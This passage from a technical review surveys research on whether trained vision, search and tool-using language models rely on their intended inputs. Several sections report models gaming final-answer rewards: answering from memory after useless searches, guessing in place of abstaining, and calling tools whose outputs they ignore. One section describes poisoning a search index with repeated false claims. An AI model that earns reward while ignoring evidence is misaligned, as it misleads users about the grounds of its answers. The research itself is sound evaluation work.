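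A model can cope better with losing an input because it uses that input less. In *A Study of Dropout-Induced Modality Bias on Robustness to Missing Video Frames*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained systems to transcribe Mandarin speech from noisy audio recordings and video of the speakers' lips. Sound carries most of the information, and video helps when the sound is unclear. The table gives the percentage of characters transcribed wrongly.

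| Training | Error with full video | Error with no video |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 25.1% | 25.1% |
| Sound and full video | 21.1% | 26.7% |
| Some video hidden in every example | 23.3% | 25.9% |
| Some video hidden in half the examples, with imitation | 21.1% | 25.5% |

Hiding video in every example made the system slightly better without video and clearly worse with it. As Dai and colleagues increased the dropout rate, the transcripts became more like those of the sound-only system. To fix this, they trained the network to imitate the internal representations of a copy that received the full video (last row). This preserved the benefit of video and reduced errors when it was missing.

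Hiding the image while still rewarding correct answers creates the same pressure. Blind training, as in Ye and colleagues' geometry experiment, is the extreme case, and Xiang and colleagues' partly blacked-out training sets are a milder one.

### Rewarding a model for declining

A developer can remove that pressure by changing what earns reward when the evidence is missing. Xu, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *DeFacto*, do this with GRPO. They use software to find the parts of a picture that a question depends on, then train on three versions of the picture: the original, one with the evidence masked, and one with irrelevant areas masked. The reward for the answer is

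$$R=\begin{cases}C-\gamma_{\text{unk}}U & \text{if the evidence is visible}\\ \rho_{\text{unk}}U-\gamma_{\text{guess}}(1-U)-\gamma_{\text{corr}}C & \text{if the evidence is masked}\end{cases}$$

where $C$ is 1 for a correct answer, $U$ is 1 for the answer "Unknown", and both are otherwise 0. The other symbols are positive constants. When the evidence is masked, a correct guess costs more than a wrong one, because the model can only have reached it some other way. The version with irrelevant areas masked discourages the model from answering "Unknown" whenever it detects a mask.

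An experiment by Ahmed and colleagues shows why such controls are needed. They trained models on example replies rather than with reward. Each question came with its own image and a correct answer, or with an unsuitable image and a reply declining to answer. They varied which kinds of image the training included. The table gives results for a 7-billion-weight model, and its middle three columns show the share of replies that were mirages.

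| Images in training | Blank image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, another kind | Failed to answer with the right image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and blank | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
| All four kinds | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

Training on right images alone taught the model to answer almost regardless of what it received. Adding blank images taught it to decline when the image was blank, but not to check whether a real image suited the question. Training on all four kinds also reduced mirages on wrong images, but the model then declined many questions it should have answered.

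The full method first trains the connection between the image encoder and the language part to match questions with suitable images. In all 15 training runs, which covered ten open models, it reduced the mirage rate, from 45–88% to 3–18%. In separate tests on a 72-billion-weight model, the rate fell from 28% to 10%.

Learning when to decline doesn't ensure that a model uses the image when it answers. In the invented chart questions, a model could check that a suitable chart is present and then answer "December" from the question's wording. It would earn full reward on blank images by declining, and it would be right 90% of the time on real charts. Counterfactual pairs would expose this strategy, because both charts are suitable and the model would answer "December" for both.

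Reinforcement learning can reward a model for declining only if the model sometimes declines. *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026) addresses this problem for models that draw a box around a described object. Before training, the model rarely answers "None" when the object is absent, so a GRPO group may contain no such answer to reward. The method therefore forces some "None" answers early in training.

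The reward may also be too coarse. *HumblePRM* (2026) tested whether models decline when an image is ambiguous and give the lack of visual evidence as the reason. The models did both 48.7% of the time before training and 48.3% after training with a reward for the final decision alone. Rewarding the individual reasoning steps raised the rate to 61.6%. The paper's explanation is that a reward for the final decision can't distinguish a model that misses the ambiguity from one that notices it but answers anyway.

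### Knowledge that cannot be hidden

A developer can blank an image, withhold a caption or leave out a document, but can't hide the knowledge in a model's weights this way. That knowledge isn't a separate input, and the weights that store it also process the document.

A developer therefore can't use one-sided dropout to steer a model from memory towards a retrieved document. The developer can hide only the document, which is the intended channel. If correct answers still earn reward when it is hidden, the model learns to answer from memory. Rewarding "I don't know" whenever the document is missing would avoid that, but it would also discourage the model from using sound knowledge when a search fails. The developer could instead leave the document in place and ask about made-up facts, which the model can't have memorised.

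## Does a model trained to search use the documents it finds?

A search agent is a language model that writes queries and reads the passages a search engine returns. It can answer a question from those passages or from its parametric knowledge, and a reward for the final answer is the same either way. In experiments with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained agents mostly followed the passages when researchers altered a fact in them. But some of their correct answers had no support in the passages they retrieved, and training on final answers made one agent much more likely to guess when the evidence was missing.

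The intended channel may be either the document or the model's memory, since a document can be newer than that memory, or false. *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between memory and text substantially reduce performance on tasks that require a lot of knowledge but have little effect on tasks that require little. Pushing a model to rely more on the text can therefore help or harm.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which six models abandoned learned answers in over 60% of cases when a passage came first, whether or not the passage was relevant to the question.

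### Reliance on documents rises, then falls

Before reinforcement learning, developers usually apply *instruction tuning*, which trains a model to reproduce good replies to example requests. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that this tuning at first increases the model's reliance on text supplied with a request, but that much of the increase later disappears. The initial increase might be expected, since some of the example requests come with a text to work from.

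One study tuned three open models of about 7 billion parameters on three public datasets and, during tuning, tested them with passages that contradicted what they had already learned. One passage implied that the capital of France was Lyon. Llama2-7B followed the supplied text in 30% of conflicts before tuning, 60% at the peak and about 35% later. The peak often came well before the model had gone through the training data once. Average scores on standard benchmarks, including a reading-comprehension test, kept rising as reliance on the text fell. Telling the model to give priority to the text didn't prevent the decline.

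To find the cause, they filtered the training data in three ways:

- Removing examples that named countries or capitals didn't stop the decline on questions about capitals. The model was therefore not just memorising facts that competed with the test passages.
- Keeping only the examples that came with a text, about 30% of one dataset, didn't stop it either.
- Removing the quarter of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the text almost eliminated it.

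The harm therefore seems to come from examples in which the text is redundant. One such example asks which country Lionel Messi plays for and supplies an overview of his career. A model that already associates Messi with Argentina can answer without reading the overview.

Goyal and colleagues proved that reliance on the supplied text can rise and then fall in a simplified one-layer model, which divides its attention between the text and the subject of the question. At first, the model does badly on examples that require the text, so these produce the largest updates and move attention towards the text. As those errors shrink, examples where the text is redundant make up more of the remaining loss. The subject's name predicts their answers better than the text does, so attention moves back to the subject. Unlike in blocking, where the model never learns to use the second channel, the model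 here learns to use the text and then partly stops.

The mix of training examples matters too. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) found that requests depending on a supplied text were rare in all three instruction datasets it examined. *Instruction Tuning with and without Context* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues) reports that models trained with supplied texts rely more on them, and less on memory, than models trained without them. This is compatible with a decline in reliance on supplied texts during training, because a model's reliance can end below its own peak and still be higher than that of a model trained without them.

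Greater reliance on supplied text can also reduce accuracy. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) tuned models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with varying amounts of supplied text. More text in training improved accuracy when the test included useful text, but generally lowered it when the text was missing or contradicted the right answer.

### Short false claims and longer false passages

How a document presents a claim also affects whether a model follows it. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compared three small models with their instruction-tuned versions. Each model received a false claim in either a short form, a single sentence such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball," or a long form, a passage that also described a career in the NBA, the American professional league. The table shows how often the models followed the false claim.

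| | One sentence, untuned | One sentence, tuned | Passage, untuned | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuned models usually did not follow the bare sentence but followed the passage 88–99% of the time. The passage also repeats the claim, so repetition may explain part of the difference. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models similarly accepted coherent evidence against what they had learned but resisted mixed evidence, especially about popular facts.

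Pandere and colleagues also studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Mostly the same heads resolved the conflict before and after tuning, but their strengths changed. Suppressing five of these heads in the untuned Gemma model made it follow the false claim 83 percentage points less often, while suppressing random heads had almost no effect. Tuning therefore seems to adjust a mechanism that formed during pretraining.

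The paper interprets the tuned models' resistance to single sentences as healthy scepticism. But every claim in the test was false, so the results can't show whether the models would also reject a short, true correction. The comparison also has only a start and an end point, so it could not have detected a rise and fall like the one in *Context-Parametric Inversion*.

### One reward for reading and remembering

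Search-R1 is a widely used recipe for training search agents with reinforcement learning. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) describes the standard setup. The agent can search 21 million passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia up to four times, and each search returns three passages. The reward depends on whether the final answer exactly matches the reference answer.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia. In one attempt, it answers "Canberra" from memory. In a second, it searches, finds a passage about the capital and takes the answer from it. In a third, it searches, gets three passages about Australian football and answers correctly from memory anyway. All three attempts get the same reward and, under GRPO, the same advantage. If a fourth attempt is wrong, that advantage is positive, so training makes the useless query in the third attempt more likely, just as it does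 the useful query in the second.

Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Search-G1*, distinguish these attempts with two tests:

- *The closed-book test* disables search and asks the question again. If the answer is right, memory is enough. An untrained 3-billion-parameter model passed on 14% of the questions in Natural Questions, a standard question-answering benchmark.
- *The evidence-deletion test* stops the agent just before its final answer and deletes every retrieved passage, but keeps the question, the queries and the written reasoning. The agent then finishes. If its answer changes, it depended on the passages.

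In one set of 3,663 correct answers from the 3-billion-parameter model, 1,648 (45%) stayed the same after the retrieved documents were deleted. An answer can stay the same because the model remembers it or because the reasoning already contains it. A stricter test that also deleted the reasoning gave the same result in about 95% of cases, so copying from the reasoning doesn't explain most of the unchanged answers.

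### A reward that depends on both tests

Running these tests on every training attempt would be expensive, so Cheng and colleagues trained two probes to predict the results from the model's activations. One estimates $b$, the probability that memory is enough for the question. The other estimates $d$, the probability that the answer depends on the passages. A correct answer earns

$$R=\begin{cases}1+0.6\,d\,(1-b)-0.02\,c & \text{if the agent searched}\\ 1+0.5\,b & \text{if it answered directly}\end{cases}$$

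where $c$ is 1 if the agent searched more than once and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer earns 0.05, so any correct answer earns far more than any wrong one. Some invented probabilities show how the reward treats the three attempts.

| | Memory probably not enough ($b=0.1$) | Memory probably enough ($b=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 1.05 | 1.45 |
| Searches once and uses the passages ($d=0.9$) | 1.49 | 1.05 |
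| Searches once and ignores the passages ($d=0.1$) | 1.05 | 1.01 |

A model earns the most reward by using the passages when its memory is unreliable and by answering directly when its memory is reliable. Searching and then answering from memory never earns the most reward.

GRPO partly undoes this design. If every attempt in a group is correct and searched once, the factor $(1-b)$ is the same for all of them, and dividing by the spread of the rewards removes it. The update then favours using the passages just as strongly when memory is enough as when it isn't. The factor matters only when the group also contains other kinds of attempts, such as ones where the model answers directly. The design still allows a group of all-correct attempts to produce an update, which a reward for correctness alone can't do.

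The probes also go out of date as the model changes. After 150 training steps, the original probe for $b$ was no better than chance, so Cheng and colleagues aimed to refit both probes every 25 steps.

### Altered facts and unsupported answers

To find out which source the agents followed, the researchers took questions that an agent had answered correctly after a search, replaced the answer in the retrieved passages with another name or value, and had the agent answer again. Separately, three people judged whether the original passages supported 180 correct answers from each 3-billion-parameter agent.

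| | Kept its old answer after the change (3B) | Kept its old answer after the change (7B) | Correct answers without support (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, no training | 6.9% | 6.1% | 21.1% |
| Search-R1 | 4.9% | 4.6% | 17.2% |
| Search-G1 | 3.4% | 2.8% | 5.0% |

When the passages contradicted an earlier correct answer, all the agents usually abandoned that answer, and Search-R1 training made them slightly more likely to do so. This is evidence against the worry that rewarding final answers teaches agents to ignore documents. But it doesn't show that the agents needed the documents, since they might have given the same answers from memory.

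The human judgments are better evidence that a model can search and still answer from memory. The judges found that the passages the Search-R1 agent retrieved did not support 17.2% of its correct answers, so those answers must have come from memory or a guess. Search-G1 lowered this share to 5.0%. The share was 18.3% when the researchers removed the part of the reward for depending on the passages, so that part probably explains the improvement.

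An agent trained with GPT-5 judging the evidence did about as well as Search-G1. On 600 shared questions, 35.5% of its answers were both correct and supported, compared with 36.0% of Search-G1's.

Search-G1 also raised the smaller model's accuracy on Natural Questions from 35.2% to 45.3%, while the number of searches per question fell from 3.3 to 2.1. Cheng and colleagues had modified the Search-R1 baseline by adding a bonus for correct direct answers. When they trained on Natural Questions and tested on three other datasets, Search-G1's advantage was less than one point and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

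### Repeated claims can end the search

An agent that follows its documents can still fail if it finds the wrong ones. Yang and colleagues tested this with 1,114 questions that require information from more than one passage. For each question, they left a source passage that states the answer in the collection and added up to eight paraphrases of a short false claim. With eight paraphrases, the agents switched to the false answer on 58–66% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. A 32-billion-parameter model did no better than a 7-billion-parameter one (63% and 61%).

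The next table compares a 7-billion-parameter model before and after training with the Search-R1 recipe.

| | Found the source | Gave the false answer after finding the source | Gave the false answer without finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, 1 paraphrase | 52.6% | 39.2% | 52.2% |
| Untrained, 8 paraphrases | 20.1% | 30.8% | 69.7% |
| Trained, 1 paraphrase | 72.0% | 27.0% | 56.8% |
| Trained, 8 paraphrases | 31.2% | 33.7% | 81.9% |

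Agents that had found the source were about as likely to resist eight paraphrases as one. The paraphrases did harm mainly by filling the top search results, so that the agent never reached the source. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because agents may find the source more often on easier questions.

The released Search-R1 agent also searched less after the researchers added eight paraphrases of a claim to the original collection, making about 1.9 searches per question instead of 2.49. The drop was almost the same whether the claim was true or false, which suggests that the agent tends to stop once a passage states an answer.

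After training, the model found the source more often, but it also adopted the false claim more often when it didn't find the source. When the columns are combined, the share of false answers rose from about 62% to 67% with eight paraphrases and fell from about 45% to 35% with one. The released Search-R1 agent did worse than its starting model in both conditions, so it isn't clear whether training helps a model resist a single false claim.

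### Guessing instead of abstaining

In another test, Yang and colleagues deleted the source and every other passage they could find that gave the answer, and told the agents they could abstain. The 7-billion-parameter model abstained on 47% of these questions before training. After 100 steps with the Search-R1 recipe, it abstained on 3–14%, depending on the run.

This happens because a wrong answer and an abstention both earn a reward of 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than abstaining. The original 47% wasn't very discriminating either, since every model tested abstained only 5–10 points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available.

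EchoSpec, the training method in the same paper, makes wrong answers cost something. A correct answer backed by the source earns 1, as does abstaining when the evidence is missing. Abstaining on an answerable question earns 0, and a wrong answer earns $-\lambda$. If the chance of being right is $p$ and the agent has found the source, answering has the higher expected reward when

$$p-(1-p)\lambda>0,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

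With $\lambda=0.5$, for example, the agent should answer if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

Ordinary GRPO removes this threshold because it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose an agent abstains on two of five attempts at an answerable question and answers wrongly on the other three. The abstentions then get an advantage of +1.22 and the wrong answers −0.82, whatever the value of $\lambda$. In a trial with $\lambda=0.1$, agents soon abstained on 61–79% of answerable questions. EchoSpec therefore subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

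EchoSpec also varies the documents behind each question. Some versions add paraphrases of a true or false claim, some delete the source, and some edit the source so that the right answer changes. The original and edited sources form a counterfactual pair of documents. Before reinforcement learning, the model trains on examples of agents that keep searching past the paraphrases, because reinforcement learning can't strengthen behaviour the model never produces.

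With eight paraphrases, the trained agents gave the false answer in 29–31% of cases, a rate 30–44 percentage points lower than those of seven released search agents. But they reached the source in only 26–27% of cases, so much of the improvement probably came from abstaining or avoiding the repeated claim rather than from finding the right document.

### Keeping a correct memory

The Search-G1 experiment counted an agent as failing if it kept its original answer after the passages were altered. Other researchers count this as success, because the altered passages are false. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces Knowledgeable-R1, which rewards the true answer whether the supplied passage is true or false.

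Plain GRPO has trouble teaching this. When the passage is false, every attempt may repeat its claim and earn 0, which leaves no difference to learn from. Knowledgeable-R1 brings in answers from memory:

1. The model answers the question several times without the passage and several times with it.
2. The software places the answers from memory after the prompt that includes the passage, as if the model had written them there.
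3. It compares the rewards of both kinds of answer in one group and updates the model.

Suppose four answers based on a false passage are all wrong, and three of four answers from memory are right. In the combined group of eight, each right answer has an advantage of +1.29, so the model becomes more likely to give it even when the false passage is present. The method also reduces the penalty for answers from memory that score below the group average, so that the model doesn't stop answering from memory altogether.

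The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy, averaged over three test sets of each kind. Half of the training passages were true and half were false.

| | True passages | False passages |
|---|---|---|
| No passage supplied | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| Passage supplied, no training | 68.8% | 10.9% |
| GRPO | 78.3% | 24.2% |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% |

Knowledgeable-R1 was much more accurate than GRPO when passages were false and about a point less accurate when they were true. On questions the model could answer from memory, Knowledgeable-R1 reached 78.4% accuracy with false passages, compared with 55.5% for GRPO.

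Better judgment about when to trust a passage may explain only part of the gain. The trained model did better with false passages than the untrained model did with none, so it may also have become better at recalling or guessing answers. The false passages in training and testing came from the same benchmark, so the model may have learned to recognise their style. It still improved over GRPO by 3.6 and 0.3 points on two multi-step datasets it hadn't trained on.

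Documents can contradict each other as well as the model's memory. In *ReCon*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models on both kinds of conflict and found that improving at one could make a model worse at the other. These are the 7-billion-parameter model's scores, out of 100, for overlap with the reference answer.

| | Documents conflict with each other | Documents conflict with memory |
|---|---|---|
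| GRPO on both kinds together | 78.4 | 74.2 |
| GRPO on document conflicts, then memory conflicts | 70.8 | 77.3 |
| GRPO on memory conflicts, then document conflicts | 79.7 | 69.2 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 74.8 | 78.2 |
| ReCon | 82.0 | 83.0 |

ReCon measures the average size of the advantages for each kind of conflict. If a share $p$ of the attempts in a group are right, the group's average is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is 0.98 when two of five attempts are right, 0.80 when one is, and 0 when none are. The kind of conflict with more all-wrong groups therefore tends to have less influence on training. ReCon gives the kind with the smaller average extra attempts, which restart failed answers from points where the model's uncertainty rose sharply.

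When Ma and colleagues distributed the same number of extra attempts without regard to the type of conflict, the scores were 82.3 and 74.2. Allocating the attempts by conflict type therefore accounts for most of the improvement on memory conflicts. The reference answers in the training data, not the method, determine whether documents or memory deserve more trust.

### Questions that memory cannot answer

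Developers can also keep the ordinary reward and choose questions that require the documents, as Ye and colleagues did with plots. The documents can contain made-up facts, such as the name of an invented town's mayor, which the model can find only there. They can also alter a fact about something real, so that answering from memory gives the wrong answer. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) includes altered facts in its training data to make a model rely more on retrieved text.

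A drawback of altered facts about real subjects is that they reward the model for accepting falsehoods about things it has learned correctly. Goyal and colleagues added such examples to an instruction dataset, increasing its size by 10%. The model became better at following biographies with altered details, but not at ending a famous quotation with the wrong word when asked. Its reading-comprehension score fell from 76% to 62%, perhaps because the passages in that test agree with real facts.

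Invented facts avoid this conflict with memory, but the model can memorize them if they are reused. Goyal and colleagues proved, in their simplified model, that even one training step on an example whose answer depends on its text begins to store that answer in the weights. A developer therefore needs a steady supply of new invented facts.

A third option is to use real facts and select questions for which the documents add information. *Dr. Free* (Qian, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to write questions and another to answer them by searching. Earlier systems of this kind rewarded the question writer for difficult questions. The researchers examined one of these systems and found that the writer had produced more than 80% of its supposedly multi-step questions without searching, and the passage it started from already contained most of the answers.

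Dr. Free starts from a chain of linked facts, each with its own passage. A frozen model computes $\ell$, the average log-probability per token of the right answer, with different passages available. The question's *information gain* is

$$g=\ell(\text{all passages})-\max_{b\in B}\ell(b)$$

where $B$ is a set of shortcuts: no passage at all, the starting passage alone, the results of a single search, and each passage in the chain on its own. The question writer earns $3\tanh(g/3)$ if $g$ is positive and nothing for the gain otherwise, plus a small reward for correct format.

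For example, suppose $\ell$ is −0.2 with all the passages and −1.6 with the best shortcut. The gain is 1.4 and earns 1.31. If the model remembers the answer well enough for $\ell$ to be −0.3 without any passage, the gain is at most 0.1 and earns at most 0.10.

Across five starting models, Dr. Free scored 1.7–9.5 points higher on multi-step questions than the earlier system. The answering model is still rewarded only for its final answer, so any increase in its reliance on documents has to come from the questions. But the selection can still favor questions that the model could often answer without searching. If the answer is a single token with a probability of 60% from memory and 90% with all the passages, the question still scores about 0.40 when memory is the best shortcut. To exclude such questions, a developer would also need to cap the answer's probability without any passage.

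## Does a model trained to call tools use what they return?

Some models use what their tools return, but many of their calls make no difference to the answer. When researchers replaced the images that a zoom tool returned with random ones, one model's accuracy stayed the same and another's fell sharply. Reinforcement learning has also led some models to stop calling tools. All this evidence comes from open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

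The most closely tested tool is crop-and-zoom. The model specifies a region of the picture, and software cuts it out, enlarges it and returns it as a new image, so the model can read details too small to make out in the whole picture. The returned crop is the intended channel, but the model still has the original picture and the question. It can call the tool, ignore the result and still earn the full reward, like a search agent that answers from memory after a useless query.

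### Three routes to an answer

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) separates three routes from the inputs to the answer. Here $I$ is the image, $Q$ the question, $T$ the text of the tool call, $O$ the returned image and $Y$ the answer.

- *Directly:* $(I,Q)\to Y$. The model answers from the original picture or the wording, and the call plays no part.
- *Through the returned image:* $(I,Q)\to T\to O\to Y$. The call selects a region, and what the crop shows affects the answer. This is the route the designers want.
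- *Through the act of calling:* $(I,Q)\to T\to Y$. Making the call changes the answer whatever comes back, for example by making the model more confident in its first guess.

One test question asks what a glove is made of. The model DeepEyes wrote that rubber is common for food-handling gloves and that it would zoom in to confirm. The researchers had set the tool to return random noise, but DeepEyes wrote that the glove did look like rubber and gave rubber as its answer.

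A single example isn't enough to distinguish the direct route from the act of calling, so the researchers audited six models in three ways: they removed the tool, replaced every image it returned, and replaced one image at a time.

### Replacing every returned image

The main replacement was a crop of the same shape from a random part of the same picture. The table gives results on V\*, a 191-question test of finding small objects in large photographs.

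| | Accuracy without the tool | With the tool | With random crops | Calls per question, normal / random crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0.9 / 0.9 |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.1 / 0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 1.1 / 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 1.1 / 6.5 |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 2.1 / 9.1 |

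With random crops, DeepEyes's accuracy rose by 0.5 points, or one question, while Mini-o3's fell by 64.2 points. Thyme's accuracy changed little, but this is weak evidence of how it treats crops because it rarely requests one.

Part of Mini-o3's drop came from running out of tool calls. The model often detected that a crop didn't show what it had requested and tried again, and it reached the limit of 12 calls on 84.8% of questions. Attempts that ended without an answer counted as wrong. When the researchers made the models answer at the limit, accuracy recovered to 36.6% for Mini-o3, 73.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 69.6% for Qwen3-VL-4B.

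Wang and colleagues interpret the remaining drop as a loss of useful evidence, but allow that other reactions may contribute. Those reactions probably account for most of it. All three models scored well below their accuracy without the tool, even though they still had the original picture. For Mini-o3, the tool normally adds only 5.5 points, yet the drop after forced answers was 51.2 points. Misleading crops and long failed searches must therefore also do harm. The drop shows that Mini-o3 reacts strongly to what the tool returns, but it is a large overestimate of how much the real crops help.

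The score also depends on what replaces the tool's output. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 61.8% when the tool returned black images, about twice its score with random crops. In one example, the model treated the black image as a technical fault and went back to the original picture.

### Visual Evidence Gain

Replacing one image at a time avoids the repeated searches. The researchers stop the model at a given call, insert the marker that opens an answer, and read off the probability of each multiple-choice option. They then compute the gap between the correct option $Y^*$ and the strongest wrong one:

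$$g=P(Y^*)-\max_{k\neq Y^*}P(k)$$

They measure this gap before the call ($g_{\text{before}}$), after the call with its real crop ($g_{\text{real}}$), and after the same call with a random crop ($g_{\text{random}}$). *Visual Evidence Gain* (VEG) is the extra improvement that the real crop brings:

$$\text{VEG}=(g_{\text{real}}-g_{\text{before}})-(g_{\text{random}}-g_{\text{before}})=g_{\text{real}}-g_{\text{random}}$$

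Suppose the gap is 0.10 before a call, 0.75 after the real crop and 0.50 after a random one. The real crop improves the gap by 0.65 and the random crop improves it by 0.40, so VEG is the difference, 0.25. The text of the call is the same in both cases, so its effect cancels out. The audit averages VEG over three random crops.

| | Average change in gap, real crop | Average change in gap, random crop | VEG |
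|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 0.412 | 0.359 | 0.053 |
| Mini-o3 | 0.113 | 0.051 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.200 | 0.001 | 0.198 |

DeepEyes kept about 87% of its improvement with a random crop, while Qwen3-VL-8B kept almost none. The DeepEyes result is the audit's best evidence that improvement can come from the act of calling a tool rather than from what the tool returns. Mini-o3's figure fell from 0.104 for the first call to 0.011 for the fourth and later calls, but its overall average doesn't show this decline.

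A VEG near zero can also mean that the model had already settled on the right answer. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap was above 0.95 before 64% of calls, and VEG for those calls was close to zero. VEG averaged 0.55 for the model's other calls.

### How many calls go unused?

The audit uses these measurements to sort each *rollout*, meaning one complete attempt at a question:

1. If the model made no call, the rollout goes in a group of its own.
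2. If the gap was above 0.95 before the first call, or no call had a VEG of at least 0.01, the label is "calling without looking".
3. If the model went on calling after the gap had passed 0.95, or used up its calls, the label is "looking without planning".
4. The remaining rollouts are "calibrated".

| | No call | Calling without looking | Looking without planning | Calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
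| DeepEyes | 19.4% | 72.8% | 0% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.1% | 58.6% | 4.2% | 24.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.2% | 70.7% | 3.1% | 20.9% |
| Mini-o3 | 10.5% | 34.6% | 9.9% | 45.0% |

The models' written reasoning gives these labels some support. The model stated its final answer before making the call in about 58% of the rollouts labelled "calling without looking", compared with about 28% of calibrated rollouts.

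But the label covers more than ignored images. A model that is already confident may zoom in to check, and a crop showing something else could have changed its answer. The label also covers misleading crops, because VEG is negative when the real crop moves the model away from the correct option. A rollout with one harmful crop falls below 0.01 and gets the same label as one whose crop had no effect. This matters more for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose best call in wrong rollouts had an average VEG of −0.43, than for DeepEyes, where 81% of calls had almost no effect in either direction.

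Wang and colleagues also report that calibrated rollouts produce most of the accuracy that tools add. For Qwen3-VL-8B, tools add 6.9 points overall, with calibrated rollouts adding 7.6 and the other groups slightly reducing the total. The definition partly guarantees this result, since a rollout counts as calibrated only if a crop made the correct answer more likely.

### Training without the returned images

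The audit tests finished models. Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, also withheld the returned images during training. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to reproduce 65,000 worked examples of tool use. One copy received the returned images, and the other received a short notice that the image output had been skipped, in both training and testing. They call this second method *TextCall*.

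| | V\* | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training, answering directly | 80.6% | 73.9% |
| Before training, with tools | 62.8% | 60.8% |
| Trained with returned images | 78.5% | 69.8% |
| Trained with TextCall | 78.0% | 71.2% |

TextCall matched the accuracy of ordinary tool training, so the training examples did not need to include the returned images to produce that accuracy. But both versions did worse than the untrained model answering directly. Both kinds of training mostly recovered accuracy the model had lost when it was put into a tool-using format, and tools gave no overall benefit that the images could explain.

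Shao and colleagues propose that the useful part of a tool call is its text, which states where to look and what to look for. Their tests give this mixed support. Using a smaller training set, they removed parts of the text and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks. Accuracy was 73.1% with the full text, 66.3% with only the reasoning, 61.8% with only the code, and 71.6% with neither. They explain the last result by saying that the model falls back on direct answers, but that also makes it hard to attribute any gain to the text. In another experiment, shuffling the coordinates among examples made no detectable difference (78.3% with the right coordinates, 78.6% with shuffled ones).

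They also gave the text to another model, Gemini-3-Flash, without any picture. It answered 73.1% of questions correctly, compared with 73.5% when given the original picture and 51.2% when given only the question. However, a model that had the picture wrote the text, and its reasoning may already reveal the answer. The researchers checked only the code for answers.

They then trained both versions with GRPO, using the same questions and a reward for correct answers and format. The version that received images stopped calling tools by step 300 and made no calls in tests at step 800. The TextCall version also stopped for a while around step 200, but it resumed and made calls on 75% of test questions at step 800.

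Those surviving calls returned only the notice, so a reward for final answers can sustain calls that provide no evidence. The model's average on the six benchmarks fell from 71.2% to 69.3% during this stage, so the calls didn't make it better overall.

Shao and colleagues suggest that the version with images learned to answer directly because doing so earned about as much reward with less effort. The TextCall version could have learned the same thing, so this doesn't explain why the two runs differed. Chance may be part of the reason, since there was only one run of each version.

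### How both results can hold

Random crops severely hurt the performance of Mini-o3, which had learned to expect real crops and to search again when one looked wrong. Withholding every crop did not hurt performance in TextCall, whose model had never received one and had learned to work without them. As with the grey canvases in geometry training, a model's dependence on an input when tested doesn't show that training required it.

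The benchmarks are also compatible with both results. All six audited models scored above 80% on V\* without any tool, so a model can do well there without receiving a crop. TextCall's example data came from the DeepEyes developers, whose first model also hardly responded to random crops.

Retraining Mini-o3 with its returned images withheld would show how much of its ability came from seeing crops, but nobody has done this yet. TextCall leaves open what happens on questions that a model can't answer without zooming. For this reason, Shao and colleagues limit their claim to current benchmarks and suggest that crops may matter more for fine visual differences that are hard to describe.

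### Better tools or a better model?

Accuracy with a tool can rise during training because the model uses the tool better or because it needs the tool less. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?*, separate the two by testing each saved version of a model with and without the tool. At any point in training,

$$\text{change with tool}=\text{change without tool}+\text{change in the tool's advantage}$$

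Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B were trained with GRPO on about 15,000 questions, with rewards only for correct final answers. When the sizes of all the changes over training are added up, changes in the tool's advantage account for 30% of the total for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 22% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

These shares measure the size of the change, regardless of direction. For Qwen3-VL-8B, which its developers had already trained to zoom, the change was negative because the model improved faster without the tool than with it, making the tool less useful. The 22% is therefore not the share of improvement due to better tool use.

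A control run supports the view that most of the learning did not depend on tools. Models trained on the same questions without tool access scored 64.4% and 67.8% when tested without tools, while those trained with access scored 63.6% and 68.1% on the same test.

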